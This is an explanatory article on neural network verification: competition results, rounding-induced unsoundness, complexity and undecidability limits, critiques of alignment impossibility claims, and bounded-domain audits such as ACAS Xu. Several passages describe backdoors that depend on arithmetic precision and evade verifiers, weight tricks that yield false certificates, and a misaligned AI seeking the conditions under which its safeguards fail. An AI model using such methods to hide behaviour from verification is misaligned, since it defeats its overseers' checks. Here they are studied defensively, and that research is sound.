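The number of parameters does not reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of the largest network, though some of those properties allow only one pixel to change. It left 77 problems unsolved on transformers about two thousand times smaller. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, whose weights are nearly all restricted to +1 and −1. The winner solved 38 of the 60 problems about Kaulen's certified classifiers, although Kaulen had deliberately included some that it had already failed to solve in 1,000 seconds.

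Vibecheck came second, solving only 56 fewer problems than the winner. Its two developers at Stony Brook University had an AI system, Claude Code, write it over two months. The organisers recorded no errors against it in the main track, but nobody has proved the tool correct.

Error counts in the competition include both wrong verdicts and counterexamples that were missing or invalid. Agate, a new tool, had 955 errors, which its developer blames on a last-minute bug that produced invalid counterexamples. False proofs are more worrying than bad counterexamples and harder to find, since the organisers usually don't know the right answer. They reject a proof only when another tool produces a valid counterexample, so a false proof earns full points if no tool finds one.

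A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the competition's winner. The benchmark's designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. The organisers penalised ACT on seven of the eight false properties in another benchmark. Its transformer results may be correct, but the competition provides little evidence either way.

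SoundnessBench addresses this problem with networks that contain deliberately hidden counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found 45 of them and PyRAT found seven, though α,β-CROWN also received its only penalty on this benchmark. For another benchmark, Edoardo Manino turned logic puzzles with known answers into ReLU networks, so that the organisers can recognise a wrong verdict even when every tool agrees on it.

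### Real numbers and rounded numbers

The calculations above use exact real numbers, but deployed networks round, so their outputs can depend on the order of addition. The common 32-bit floating-point format keeps 24 binary digits, so 2^24 + 1 rounds to 2^24. Adding 2^24, 1 and −2^24 in that order gives 0, while adding 2^24, −2^24 and 1 gives 1.

Rounding affects what counts as a counterexample. Earlier competitions accepted inputs that broke a property only within a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could both be valid. In 2026 the organisers required the input to meet its limits exactly. If the output broke the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but the result could not overturn another tool's proof.

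Researchers have known for years that rounding can invalidate proofs. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presented inputs that showed that two verifiers were unsound. Szász and colleagues built networks that behave differently depending on the machine. They added a unit that computes a sum like the one above and connected it to a backdoor that makes the network misclassify nearly everything. One network recognised 98.11% of handwritten digits in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, which was sensitive to the order of addition, went from 0.11% to 98.11% on the same graphics processor when given ten images at a time instead of one.

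All eight verifiers tested, including earlier relatives of α,β-CROWN, missed the backdoor that depends on precision and the hardest one that depends on order, though none of the machines in the study triggered that order-dependent backdoor.

Rounding seems to matter much less in ordinary networks than in these, which were built to deceive. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested a certifier whose own code has a formal proof. The certifier uses a number L that limits how fast the gap between two classes' scores can change as the input moves. If the gap is 2, L is 5 and the input moves by at most 0.3, the gap can shrink by at most 1.5, so the label stays the same.

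For normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only for input changes of about two millionths or less, which are too small to matter in practice. A search at the usual sizes found none. He then added a bias of a million to each unit in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and cancelled it in the next layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, and the classifier's accuracy stayed above 98%. But the large numbers magnified the rounding errors, making 24 of the 9,549 certificates for test images false. For a CIFAR-10 classifier altered the same way, 370 certificates were false, or 7.9%. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic is therefore least reliable when the weights come from an untrusted source.

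### Attempts at repair

One remedy is to fix the order of addition, precision and rounding that the deployed network uses. Szász and colleagues note that bound propagation would be sound if it then used the same ones. Software can make results reproducible, but *TAO* (2025) points out that this slows computation considerably and takes considerable engineering effort. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, which can keep rounding errors within known limits.

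Engineers could also verify the program that runs the network, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what this can catch. The function x/(|x| + 1) always rises with x in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls slightly just above x = 15. The paper also tests eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, the largest with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools were right on 11% and wrong on 3%, and gave no verdict on the rest.

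Murray's more practical solution is to calculate how much rounding could change the scores anywhere in the region and require a correspondingly larger gap. In the example above, if rounding could account for another 0.6, the gap of 2 would no longer be enough. The new certifier rejected every false certificate from the earlier experiments and took a few milliseconds per image on a laptop.

The extra caution lowered the results only slightly on most networks. For handwritten digits, the share of test images that were both correctly classified and certified fell from 95.4% to 95.2%. For CIFAR-10 it fell from 36.0% to 17.0%, though measuring the network's rounding errors in advance raised it to 27.5%. The method currently handles only simple, fully connected networks, and it certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic. It also assumes standard rounding, which some specialised chips don't follow.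 Murray checked the theory with the proof assistant Rocq, but the Python program that issues the certificates has not been proved correct.

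## Why can no verifier be sound, complete and fast for every system?

Better software will solve some of the problems that the best verifiers leave unsolved, but a verifier that solves every problem correctly and quickly almost certainly cannot exist. Agarwal framed this limit as a trilemma: over the full domain, no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable for every system. The argument relies on older theorems, whose conditions determine how much the trilemma limits AI verification.

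### The trilemma in two versions

Agarwal published the trilemma in March 2026 and revised it in May. The May version has two parts, a semantic barrier and a statistical barrier. The semantic barrier is the difficulty of deciding correctly, for every system, whether its behaviour meets the specification, as a sound and complete verifier must. This problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. For systems that can run any program it is undecidable, which means that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. The statistical barrier comes from limited evidence, because a verifier that finishes in polynomial time can try only finitely many inputs, and an infinite domain always contains others on which the system could fail.

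The March version included a third barrier. Swapping two hidden units, along with their weights, changes a network's internal values but none of its outputs. Agarwal argued that the original and swapped networks can differ in alignment, because alignment depends on internal goals, while a sound verifier has to treat them alike. But the theorem also required alignment to depend only on the output the system gives for each input, which would make the two networks equally aligned. No measure of alignment can satisfy both conditions, so the theorem was only vacuously true.

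The evidence offered for the extra condition did not support it either. The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin behaved like well-aligned agents on the training levels but differently on others, so the two kinds of agent did not behave identically on every input. The May version no longer combines the two assumptions. Each of its barriers rules out a perfect verifier on its own wherever it applies.

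### What queries can and cannot settle

Agarwal illustrates the statistical barrier with classifiers that have a single adjustable number, a threshold t. The input x lies between 0 and 1, and the right output is always 1. A classifier outputs 1 if x is at least t and 0 otherwise, so it is right on a fraction 1 − t of the inputs. If a system must be right on at least 95% of inputs, the classifier with t = 0.04 passes with 96% and the one with t = 0.06 fails with 94%. They differ only on inputs from 0.04 up to 0.06. A verifier that queries nothing in that range gets the same answers from both, so it must either certify the bad one or reject the good one.

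Extra queries help slowly. Suppose the verifier fixes n query points in advance. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into n + 1 intervals, at least one of which has a length of 1/(n + 1) or more. If the threshold lies in that interval, the verifier cannot tell where, and its estimate of the score may be wrong by half the interval's length. This is Agarwal's coverage gap of at least

*1/(2(n + 1)).*

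With 49 queries the possible error is one percentage point, and with 499 it is a tenth of a point.

The example is weaker than it looks. A verifier that knows the system is a threshold classifier needs only one query, at x = 0.05, because the output there is 1 exactly when t is at most 0.05. The bound also fails if the verifier can choose each query after seeing the previous answers. It can then halve the remaining interval each time, so ten queries locate the threshold to within 1/1,024, compared with 1/11 for ten evenly spaced points.

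Queries do fail when the verifier knows nothing about the system's form. Three ReLU units are enough to make a spike:

*s(x) = 100 × [max(0, x − 0.50) − 2 max(0, x − 0.51) + max(0, x − 0.52)].*

A neural network can compute a function that is zero up to 0.50, rises to 1 at 0.51, falls back to zero at 0.52 and stays there. For any finite set of inputs a verifier tries, some network has a spike like this between two of them. Random sampling can support a statistical bound on how often the system fails, but it cannot show that the system never fails.

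These limits apply to verifiers that can only query the system. A verifier that can read the weights can compare the stored value of t with 0.05 without running the classifier. It can also find the three points where the spike's units switch on. The function is a straight line between those points, so the verifier can find the maximum by checking them and the two ends of the domain. In larger networks, bound propagation covers infinitely many inputs in one pass, as it did for every real number from 0 to 1 in the two-unit example.

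A verifier may use a network's weights, which Agarwal's March proof does not account for. In the proof, a polynomial-time verifier cannot distinguish two networks that agree on the finitely many inputs it examines, but their weights differ. Analyzing a system's internals can also cover untested inputs. The proof that insertion sort works, for example, is a few lines long and covers infinitely many lists. The statistical barrier therefore matters most for outside auditors who, unlike developers, lack the weights and can only send a model inputs and read its outputs.

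### Why checking a network is NP-complete

Checking whether a network's behavior meets a specification is hard even with access to its weights. The question "Does some input make this network violate its specification?" is in NP, the class of problems for which every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. Here, the evidence is the violating input. The problem is also NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no such method exists.

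A verifier has to decide whether a system satisfies its specification on every input, and that problem is coNP-complete. A procedure that always answers this question also answers the opposite one, whether some input violates the specification, but the two answers require different evidence. Anyone can check a counterexample quickly, but unless NP and coNP are the same class, some true properties have no short certificate in any proof system.

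Katz and colleagues published the NP-completeness result in 2017. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in the proof and repaired them. The repaired proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Take four statements a, b, c and d, each true or false, and three demands:

1. a or b or c is true.
2. a is false, or b is true, or c is false.
3. b is false, or c is true, or d is true.

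Now let a, b, c and d be inputs between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false. In the version with a single hidden layer, the network computes

*y = |a − ½| + |b − ½| + |c − ½| + |d − ½| − max(0, 1 − a − b − c) − max(0, a + c − b − 1) − max(0, b − c − d).*

The network needs 11 hidden units, since each absolute value takes two. Each absolute value is at most ½, and reaches ½ only when its input is exactly 0 or 1. Each of the last three terms subtracts 1 if its demand fails and nothing if it is met. So y reaches 2 only at a solution of the puzzle, and the property "y is below 2 for every input" is true exactly when the puzzle has no solution. Here the property is false, because a = b = d = 1 and c = 0 gives y = 2.

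With 100 statements, the network has 200 units plus one for each demand, but there are 2^100 (about 10^30) possible solutions. A verifier that was always right and fast would solve every puzzle of this kind quickly.

One gap in the 2017 proof was a component that was meant to force each input close to 0 or 1 but let through every value from 0 to 1. The other was the assumption that a violating input can always be written down in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange show that it can by guessing which units are on and which are off. As in branch and bound, linear programming then finds a violation in polynomial time if that combination allows one.

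This argument works even when the inputs range over all real numbers, so the full domain does not put the problem in a harder class. A bounded domain does not make the problem easy either, since the inputs in the puzzle network all lie between 0 and 1. Agarwal's March version gives exact verification over a bounded box as an example of a sound and tractable method, but it calls the method polynomial only for networks of fixed size. Tractability depends on how running time grows with network size, so a polynomial bound for fixed-size networks does not show that the method is tractable. Interval arithmetic and CROWN are fast on large networks because they give up completeness and may return "unknown".

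Sälzer and Lange show that the difficulty remains even in simple networks whose weights and biases take only three values, one negative, one zero and one positive. Limiting the number of ReLU units helps, because the verifier can then try every on/off combination in polynomial time. An earlier version, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), concluded that there are unlikely to be other practically useful classes of networks that are easy to verify.

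### Whose worst case?

If P and NP differ, NP-hardness means that any fast and sound verifier will fail to certify some good networks, but it doesn't predict which ones. α,β-CROWN settled every problem about the ACAS Xu networks, even though they are far larger than the puzzle network. It failed on many problems about small vision transformers, although nobody had designed them to encode logic puzzles.

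In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) defends the focus on the worst case by arguing that highly capable systems are powerful optimisers, so a misaligned one will seek out the rare conditions under which its safeguards fail, even if it behaves well on average. That is a good reason to want proofs that cover every input. But the hardness theorem concerns the networks that are hardest to verify, and developers can use certified training to produce networks that are easier to verify, with some loss of accuracy.

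Someone who supplies weights to others can deliberately make the network hard to verify. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, they can plant behaviours in it that no efficient procedure can find, even with full access to the weights. A sound verifier would return "unknown" for such a network, and the recipient could refuse to use it.

### Rice's theorem

A network that runs once, from input to output, does a fixed amount of work. A language model that reasons in text can keep computing, because each word it writes becomes part of its next input. With no limit on how much it writes, it can carry out any computation, a property known as Turing-completeness. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves this for transformers with softmax attention, the standard kind, given a suitable way of encoding the relative positions of words.

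Rice's theorem (1953) covers any property that depends only on what a program computes and that some programs have and others don't, such as never giving a forbidden output. For any Turing-complete class of systems, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has such a property.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) gives an informal version of the proof. It assumes that a verifier V always finishes and always answers correctly. We can then write a program M that runs a copy of V on M's own code, which a program can obtain by a standard trick. M gives a forbidden output if V approves it, and only permitted outputs if V rejects it. V is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

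The argument holds however much time V has, which undermines the idea of a three-way trade-off between soundness, completeness and speed. The March version of the trilemma lists soundness and generality, its term for completeness over the full domain, as compatible if the verifier gives up tractability. This is right for ReLU networks, but no verifier for Turing-complete systems can be both sound and complete, however long it runs. A sound verifier can still handle M by returning "unknown", but this makes it incomplete.

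Rice's theorem also does not rule out proofs about individual programs. Java is Turing-complete, so no algorithm can decide for every Java program whether it finishes. But the group that found the TimSort bug proved that the repaired program always finishes. They were working with one particular program, and they knew why its developers expected it to work.

Even when a question is undecidable for a whole class of programs, it has a definite answer for each program in the class, and somebody may be able to prove that answer. Some arguments about AI overlook this. For example, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses the theorems of Gödel and Turing to conclude that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways.

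Gödel showed that any consistent system of axioms that covers ordinary arithmetic, and whose axioms a computer can list, leaves some true statements unprovable. A safety property of a particular AI could in principle be one of these statements, in which case nobody could prove it from those axioms. A developer could still look for a different design that serves the same purpose and is easier to prove safe.

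### Finite machines

No deployed model has unlimited memory or an unlimited vocabulary. Agarwal's May version acknowledges that a fixed context window (the longest text a model can process at once) and finite precision make the question decidable, since the number of possible inputs is then finite. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of a million, there are still 10^5,000,000 possible texts of full length.

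Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) showed in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* how the difficulty depends on these limits. They studied transformer encoders that read a whole text and answer "yes" or "no", and asked whether any text makes a given encoder answer "yes". An example is asking whether a filter ever accepts a text with a forbidden pattern.

| Limits on the encoder | Difficulty of the question |
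|---|---|
| None | Undecidable |
| Maximum text length n, cost measured against n | NP-complete |
| Maximum text length n, cost measured against the digits of n | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Fixed number of bits per value, any text length | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |

NEXPTIME is the counterpart of NP in which checking the evidence may take exponential time. The two middle rows describe the same limit on length. A limit of one million takes only seven digits to write, so the time needed is much greater relative to the length of the problem's description than relative to the length of the texts. Mathematicians have proved that no polynomial-time method exists for NEXPTIME-hard problems, but they have not proved this for NP-complete problems.

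The same question is EXPSPACE-complete for transformers that use a fixed number of bits per value and a simpler kind of attention, in which each position attends to exactly one other. This means that the memory needed to answer it can grow exponentially with the size of the transformer. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proved this by showing that small transformers can check very long counts. In its introductory example, a text must consist of numbered blocks, 0000, 0001, 0010 and so on up to 1111. At the end of each block, the transformer attends to the end of the previous block and checks that the number has gone up by one. The transformer's size grows only in proportion to the number of digits, but each added digit doubles the number of blocks in the shortest text it accepts.

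Bergsträßer and colleagues stack such counts in rows to obtain transformers whose size is polynomial in n but whose shortest accepted text has at least 2^(2^n) symbols. For n = 6 that is about 18 billion billion symbols, so tests on ordinary texts would never show the transformer accepting anything.

A text of that length doesn't fit into any real context window, so a developer who needs a guarantee only for texts that fit only has to solve the bounded problem from the table, which is NP-complete. That is much easier in theory, but Bergsträßer and colleagues acknowledge that transformers remain largely out of reach of verification tools in practice. They suggest looking for kinds of transformer that cannot count as high, which might be easier to check.

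### Stronger claims of impossibility

Yao's argument extends beyond computational difficulty, claiming five separate proofs that safe, highly capable AI cannot be achieved. According to these proofs, safe systems are vanishingly rare, nobody can check them efficiently, the necessary training data cannot be collected, the safety rules do not fit into a network, and training for capability works against safety.

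The claim about checking is the best supported. Yao builds a system from a logical formula with m variables. The system acts safely on inputs that make the formula true and unsafely on the rest, so it is safe on every input exactly when the formula is always true. Deciding that is coNP-complete. The problem stays just as hard when Yao allows a failure rate ε below 2^−m, because even one unsafe input out of 2^m exceeds that rate.

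Yao also claims that high-stakes systems need failure rates of one in a billion or less, and that this requirement falls within the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system. The proof does not support this, because it applies only to failure rates below 2^−m. One in a billion is below 2^−m only if m is at most 29, and such a system has at most 537 million inputs, which a computer can test one by one. Checking a very low failure rate may still be hard for larger m, but showing that would take a different proof.

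Yao is wrong to claim that robustly safe networks have measure zero among all settings of the weights, so that a random choice would never hit one. The argument is that an arbitrarily small change in the weights can always make a safe network unsafe, which is false for a network with some margin. Suppose the network computes f(x) = wx and its output must not exceed 1 for x between 0 and 1. Every w up to 1 is safe, and w = 0.5 remains safe under any change of less than 0.5. Random choice also produced safe policies in Yao's own simulation, where 186 of 50,000 (0.372%) met the safety limit.

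In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) doubts that alignment can be solved. He cites both Agarwal and Yao, but notes that such worst-case results do not make every restricted system or property hard to verify. They count against a general verification procedure for open-ended use.

### Building systems that can be proved

Melo and colleagues accept from Rice's theorem that nobody can verify arbitrary AI systems. They argue that developers should instead assemble systems from parts with proved properties, using operations that preserve those properties. One of the properties should be that the system always halts. Feed-forward networks already do, since they have finitely many layers and each layer takes a fixed number of steps.

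For a system that halts and takes inputs of L bits, a verifier can in principle try all 2^L inputs, but there are too many to try even for small greyscale images. Melo and colleagues therefore prefer to design the system to guarantee the property. For instance, if an output must be a probability, a final step can force every number into the range from 0 to 1, whatever the weights are. More generally, a judging function can check each output and replace any that fails with a harmless default. This works only for properties that someone can write as a computable test of an output, and they acknowledge that defining the judging function is the main difficulty.

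Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that considering only finite, halting machines does not avoid this limit. The argument uses Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the logical sentences that are true in every finite structure. The proof describes a program's complete run as a finite grid of time steps and memory cells. It then builds a sentence stating that such a grid exists and ends in a halt, which is true in some finite structure exactly when the program halts. A verifier that could certify properties across all possible finite hardware configurations would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

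The theorem is correct, but a developer rarely needs a certificate for all possible hardware. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that the question is decidable for any one fixed finite system, though deciding it can take a great deal of computation. Yao argues that checking a single system takes too long. Gumbau Mezquita instead objects to halting machines because a self-improving AI may turn itself into any configuration, so a certificate for the current version gives no assurance about the next.

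To support this, Gumbau Mezquita applies Rice's theorem to self-modification, showing that for certain rules of modification, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the modification changes its safety status. Gumbau Mezquita then infers that no algorithm can predict whether a program already known to be safe will stay safe. This does not follow, as the paper's own example shows. There, a program counts as safe if it answers every input, and the modification deletes all its answers except the one for input 0. No modified program is safe, so the correct prediction is always "no". The undecidable question is whether the program was safe before the modification.

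The prediction is undecidable for other modifications, such as one that deletes every answer equal to 1, because no algorithm can tell in general whether a program will ever give that answer. But developers don't have to permit arbitrary modifications. They could let a system rewrite everything except its output filter, which would send the harmless default if a time limit ran out. Such a system could keep changing indefinitely without ever giving an output that the filter rejects. This contradicts Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that only a system that has stopped evolving can keep its certificate, unless "evolving" must include being free to remove the filter.

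Developers could also require a proof for each new version before it runs. Because it is incomplete, a sound verifier would reject some harmless improvements. Gumbau Mezquita mentions a method of this kind, proof-carrying code, and counts it among the strategies that gain safety by giving something up.

Gumbau Mezquita's last argument for impossibility is that an AI auditing another AI must be as general as the system it audits, so it needs an auditor of its own, and the chain never ends. An auditor that had to settle every question unaided might face this problem. But if the audited system has to supply a proof, the auditor only has to check it, which a small, fixed program can do. People can verify that program once, so the chain ends at the trusted base.

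## What does an audit of a bounded domain establish?

The impossibility results concern procedures that must work for every system on every input. An engineer who needs a guarantee about one network can limit the inputs. A bounded-domain audit proves a property for every input in a specified, limited set and states what the set excludes.

### The steps of an audit

Suppose a network in an infusion pump sets the flow rate of a drug from the patient's weight and blood pressure. An audit could go as follows:

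1. The auditor states the domain, such as every weight from 40 to 120 kilograms and every mean blood pressure from 50 to 110 mmHg.
2. The auditor states the property, such as a rate of at most 0.1 millilitres per hour for each kilogram of body weight.
3. A sound verifier divides the domain into boxes. For each box it proves the property, finds a counterexample or returns "unknown".
4. The auditor reports all the boxes, including the unknown ones, with the certificates and the assumptions behind them.
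5. In use, the pump follows the network only when both measurements lie in a box where the property is proved. Otherwise it gives a fixed low rate and sounds an alarm.

The fourth step is close to Agarwal's request that anyone making a safety claim state which of soundness, completeness and tractability it gives up, what it covers and what it leaves out. An auditor can't expect the list of unknown boxes to be empty, because verification is NP-complete inside a box too.

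The fifth step extends the guarantee. Let P be the part of the domain where the verifier has proved the property φ, and let g be the pump as a whole:

*g(x) = f(x) if x is in P, and g(x) = fallback(x) otherwise.*

If the fallback meets φ outside P, then g meets φ for every reading the sensors can deliver, even though f may not. Without the run-time check, the proof does not cover a patient who weighs 130 kilograms.

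### ACAS Xu in 2017

The best-known audit of this kind concerns the collision-avoidance networks from the first section. Large airliners already carry TCAS, a warning system developed in response to midair collisions. A newer system, ACAS X, works out the best advice for each situation in advance and stores the answers in a table. The table for ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, took up more than two gigabytes, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks that imitate the table and together need less than three megabytes.

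Each combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values) has its own network. Each network uses five measurements to score each piece of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. Certification of earlier versions included 1.5 million simulated encounters.

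*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduces a solver for proving properties of these networks. The solver, also called Reluplex, extends the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear programming. It starts with values for all the units, some of which may break the ReLU rule, and repairs them one at a time. After repairing the same unit five times, it splits on that unit, as branch and bound does. After splits on about 10% of the units, the bounds often settled all the others. In a trial on eight easy problems with a limit of four hours each, Reluplex solved them all, the slowest in 93 seconds. None of the five general-purpose solvers solved more than three.

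The researchers then checked ten properties. The times are totals over all the networks that Reluplex settled.

| Situation and required output | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear" at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timeouts | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | all proved | 7.8 |
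| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear" | 42 | all proved | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear" | 1 | proved | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timeout | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | refuted | 11 |
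| 9. Intruder nearby, previous advice "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 28 |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear" | 1 | proved | 5.5 |

Reluplex refuted property 8 by finding an input for which the network's advice was neither of the two permitted options and differed from the original table. Signs of this fault in the network had already appeared in simulations, and the researchers planned to retrain it. The 35 refutations of property 2 exposed a fault in the specification. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so "clear" can get the worst score even when the intruder is far away, and the researchers later decided that this was acceptable.

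Rounding errors could make Reluplex's proofs unsound. It used rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. The program measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and corrected it if it exceeded a millionth, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness.

### ACAS Xu today

The verification competition now tests each of the first four properties on all 45 networks, which makes 186 problems with one for each of the other six properties. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck each settled all of them. Ladner and colleagues published the results by problem number without naming the properties, but the order is easy to recognise. For example, properties 3 and 4 each fail on three networks, and their positions in the list match the three networks that Katz and colleagues had left out.

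If the problems are in that order, PyRAT proved property 1 for all 45 networks in under three seconds each, including the four on which Reluplex ran out of time. Vibecheck needed about eight seconds for property 6, which had taken Reluplex 50 hours. PyRAT and Vibecheck ran on machines with graphics processors, so part of the speedup comes from better hardware.

Property 7 is false, and α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 0.37 seconds. The property's domain is the largest of the ten, covering every angle, every speed up to 1,200 feet per second (and at least 100 for the aircraft itself), and every distance up to 60,760 feet. A 2017 audit report that omitted the timeout on this property would have left out a property that the network violates.

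Auditors who don't want to rely on these tools can ask for proofs that a separate program checks. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* produced such proofs for several benchmarks, including ACAS Xu, and cut the time needed to check them by up to 88%.

### Agarwal's experiment

Agarwal tried to measure how much of a domain a fast, sound verifier can cover. The network had two inputs, one hidden layer of 32 ReLU units and one output. Agarwal trained it to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs lie between 0.5 and 1, and the trained network was correct on 95% of a grid of test points. Agarwal then tried to prove this property with interval arithmetic on ten nested boxes, which covered from 4% to 100% of the square.

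The largest box the verifier certified covered 49% of the square's area. It could show only that the output is at least 0.0002 on the whole square, below the required 0.5, so it returned "unknown". Agarwal presents this as confirmation of the trilemma, in which a sound and fast verifier cannot also be complete.

The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, because the network may violate the property. It was wrong on 5% of the grid points, and the paper doesn't report whether any of them lie in the square. If some do, no sound verifier could certify the whole square, and failing to certify it would not show that the method is incomplete. If the property holds, the bound of 0.0002 shows only that one pass of interval arithmetic is loose, and the same method might prove the property everywhere after dividing the square into pieces.

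A complete verifier could probably decide between these two explanations in well under a second. Each hidden unit switches on or off along a straight line, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most

*1 + 32 + (32 × 31)/2 = 529*

pieces. On each piece the network is linear, so its lowest value is at a corner. A program could compute the output at every corner and find the exact minimum over the square. The 49% is therefore a fact about one method and one set of weights, and it doesn't predict how much of a larger network's domain an auditor could cover.

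### Why volume misleads

A percentage of the area is easy to picture for two inputs, but it behaves strangely when there are many. Suppose an audit covers 90% of the range of each input. With two inputs, that is 81% of the square. With 100 inputs it is

*0.9^100 ≈ 0.00003,*

or about 0.003% of the cube. To cover half the volume, the audit would have to include 99.3% of every range. For a small colour image with 3,072 numbers, the set of all pictures within 2/255 of a given one takes up about 10^−5,543 of the space of possible images. A robustness proof for ten thousand test pictures still covers practically none of it.

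But most possible images look like static, which no camera would produce. The audit of ACAS Xu shows that a region's volume can be a poor guide to its importance. Property 3 covers cases where the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead and on a nearly opposite course, with both aircraft flying fast. This region is about one forty-millionth the size of the domain of property 7, yet it contains some of the situations in which wrong advice would be most dangerous.

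The percentage of volume covered also depends on the choice of scale. If a domain runs from 100 to 10,000 feet, an audit of 100 to 1,000 feet covers 9% of it on a linear scale but 50% on a logarithmic scale. The percentage therefore means little unless someone explains why equal volumes on the chosen scale should count equally.

One alternative is to weight inputs by how likely they are. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) computes lower and upper bounds on the probability that an ACAS Xu network violates property 2. It leaves regions with a probability below 10^−5 unexamined and includes their total probability in the gap between the bounds. Weighting by probability is more informative than measuring volume if the assumed distribution is right. It is less suitable when an attacker is looking for inputs that make the system fail,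 because the attacker can make a rare input common.

### How engineers draw the domain

Engineers need to justify their choice of domain. In transport, they start from the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which a system is supposed to work. An automated car's ODD might be daytime motorway driving at up to 110 kilometres per hour. The idea comes from the car industry, according to *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023), and has since spread to aviation, where the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been working on joint guidance.

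*Artificial Intelligence Concept Paper Issue 2* (2024), from Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, covers systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. It asks developers to show that their test data cover the whole operational design domain (ODD) and are both complete and representative. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) explains that data are complete if they include all the combinations of conditions, and representative if they follow the expected distribution. Data from a million flights in good weather could be representative of a route and still include no thunderstorm.

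EASA leaves the choice of method to the developer, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that there are no regulatory guidelines on which tools to use. ForMuLA, a joint report on formal methods by EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, proposes dividing the ODD into subspaces and checking that each contains enough examples. Its case study did this for only two categories, the mission pattern and the environment, and the researchers judged the result by eye. Collins also supplied a benchmark for the verification competition. In 2026, seven tools settled all 62 of the benchmark's problems, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples.

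Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, tried to make the completeness check exact. Their example was VerticalCAS, a related system that advises pilots to climb or descend. They divided each variable into bins, such as 30 feet of relative altitude or one second of time until the aircraft are closest. The two vertical speeds, the altitude and the time alone give about 6.1 million combinations of bins, and each further variable multiplies that number.

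The team then removes combinations that cannot lead to a collision. At the highest vertical speeds in the study, two aircraft approach each other at about 107 feet per second, so a pair that is 1,500 feet apart one second before the closest point cannot collide. Such constraints removed about 60% of the space. The method then lists every remaining bin that no test has reached.

A bin counts as covered once one test falls into it. The network could still fail elsewhere in the same bin, and Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that coverage is a precondition for correct behaviour but does not guarantee it. A verifier could replace the single test with a proof that covers every point in the bin. The engineers' analysis supplies the domain that the verifier needs, so that analysis is part of the trusted base. If someone excludes a combination as impossible and it later occurs, the proof does not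 cover it.

### When deployment leaves the domain

The main objection to bounded-domain audits is that real inputs won't stay inside the domain. Sensors fail, new aircraft fly faster than old ones, and attackers look for inputs that nobody checked. Agarwal considers it harder to make sure the domain matches the inputs a system will meet than to do the verification.

A run-time check works well for systems with a few measured inputs. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, so a program can use ten comparisons to test whether a reading lies in a given box. Engineers can verify a check this small by conventional means.

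Other domains are much harder to check. A car may need another neural network to tell whether a road is dry or a pedestrian is present, and that network can be wrong. An audit of an image classifier typically covers small regions around test pictures. A new photograph will almost never fall within 2/255 of a test picture at every pixel, so a strict check would reject nearly everything. A developer could instead run a fast verifier such as Murray's on each picture as it arrives, but a certificate of robustness would not show that the label is right.

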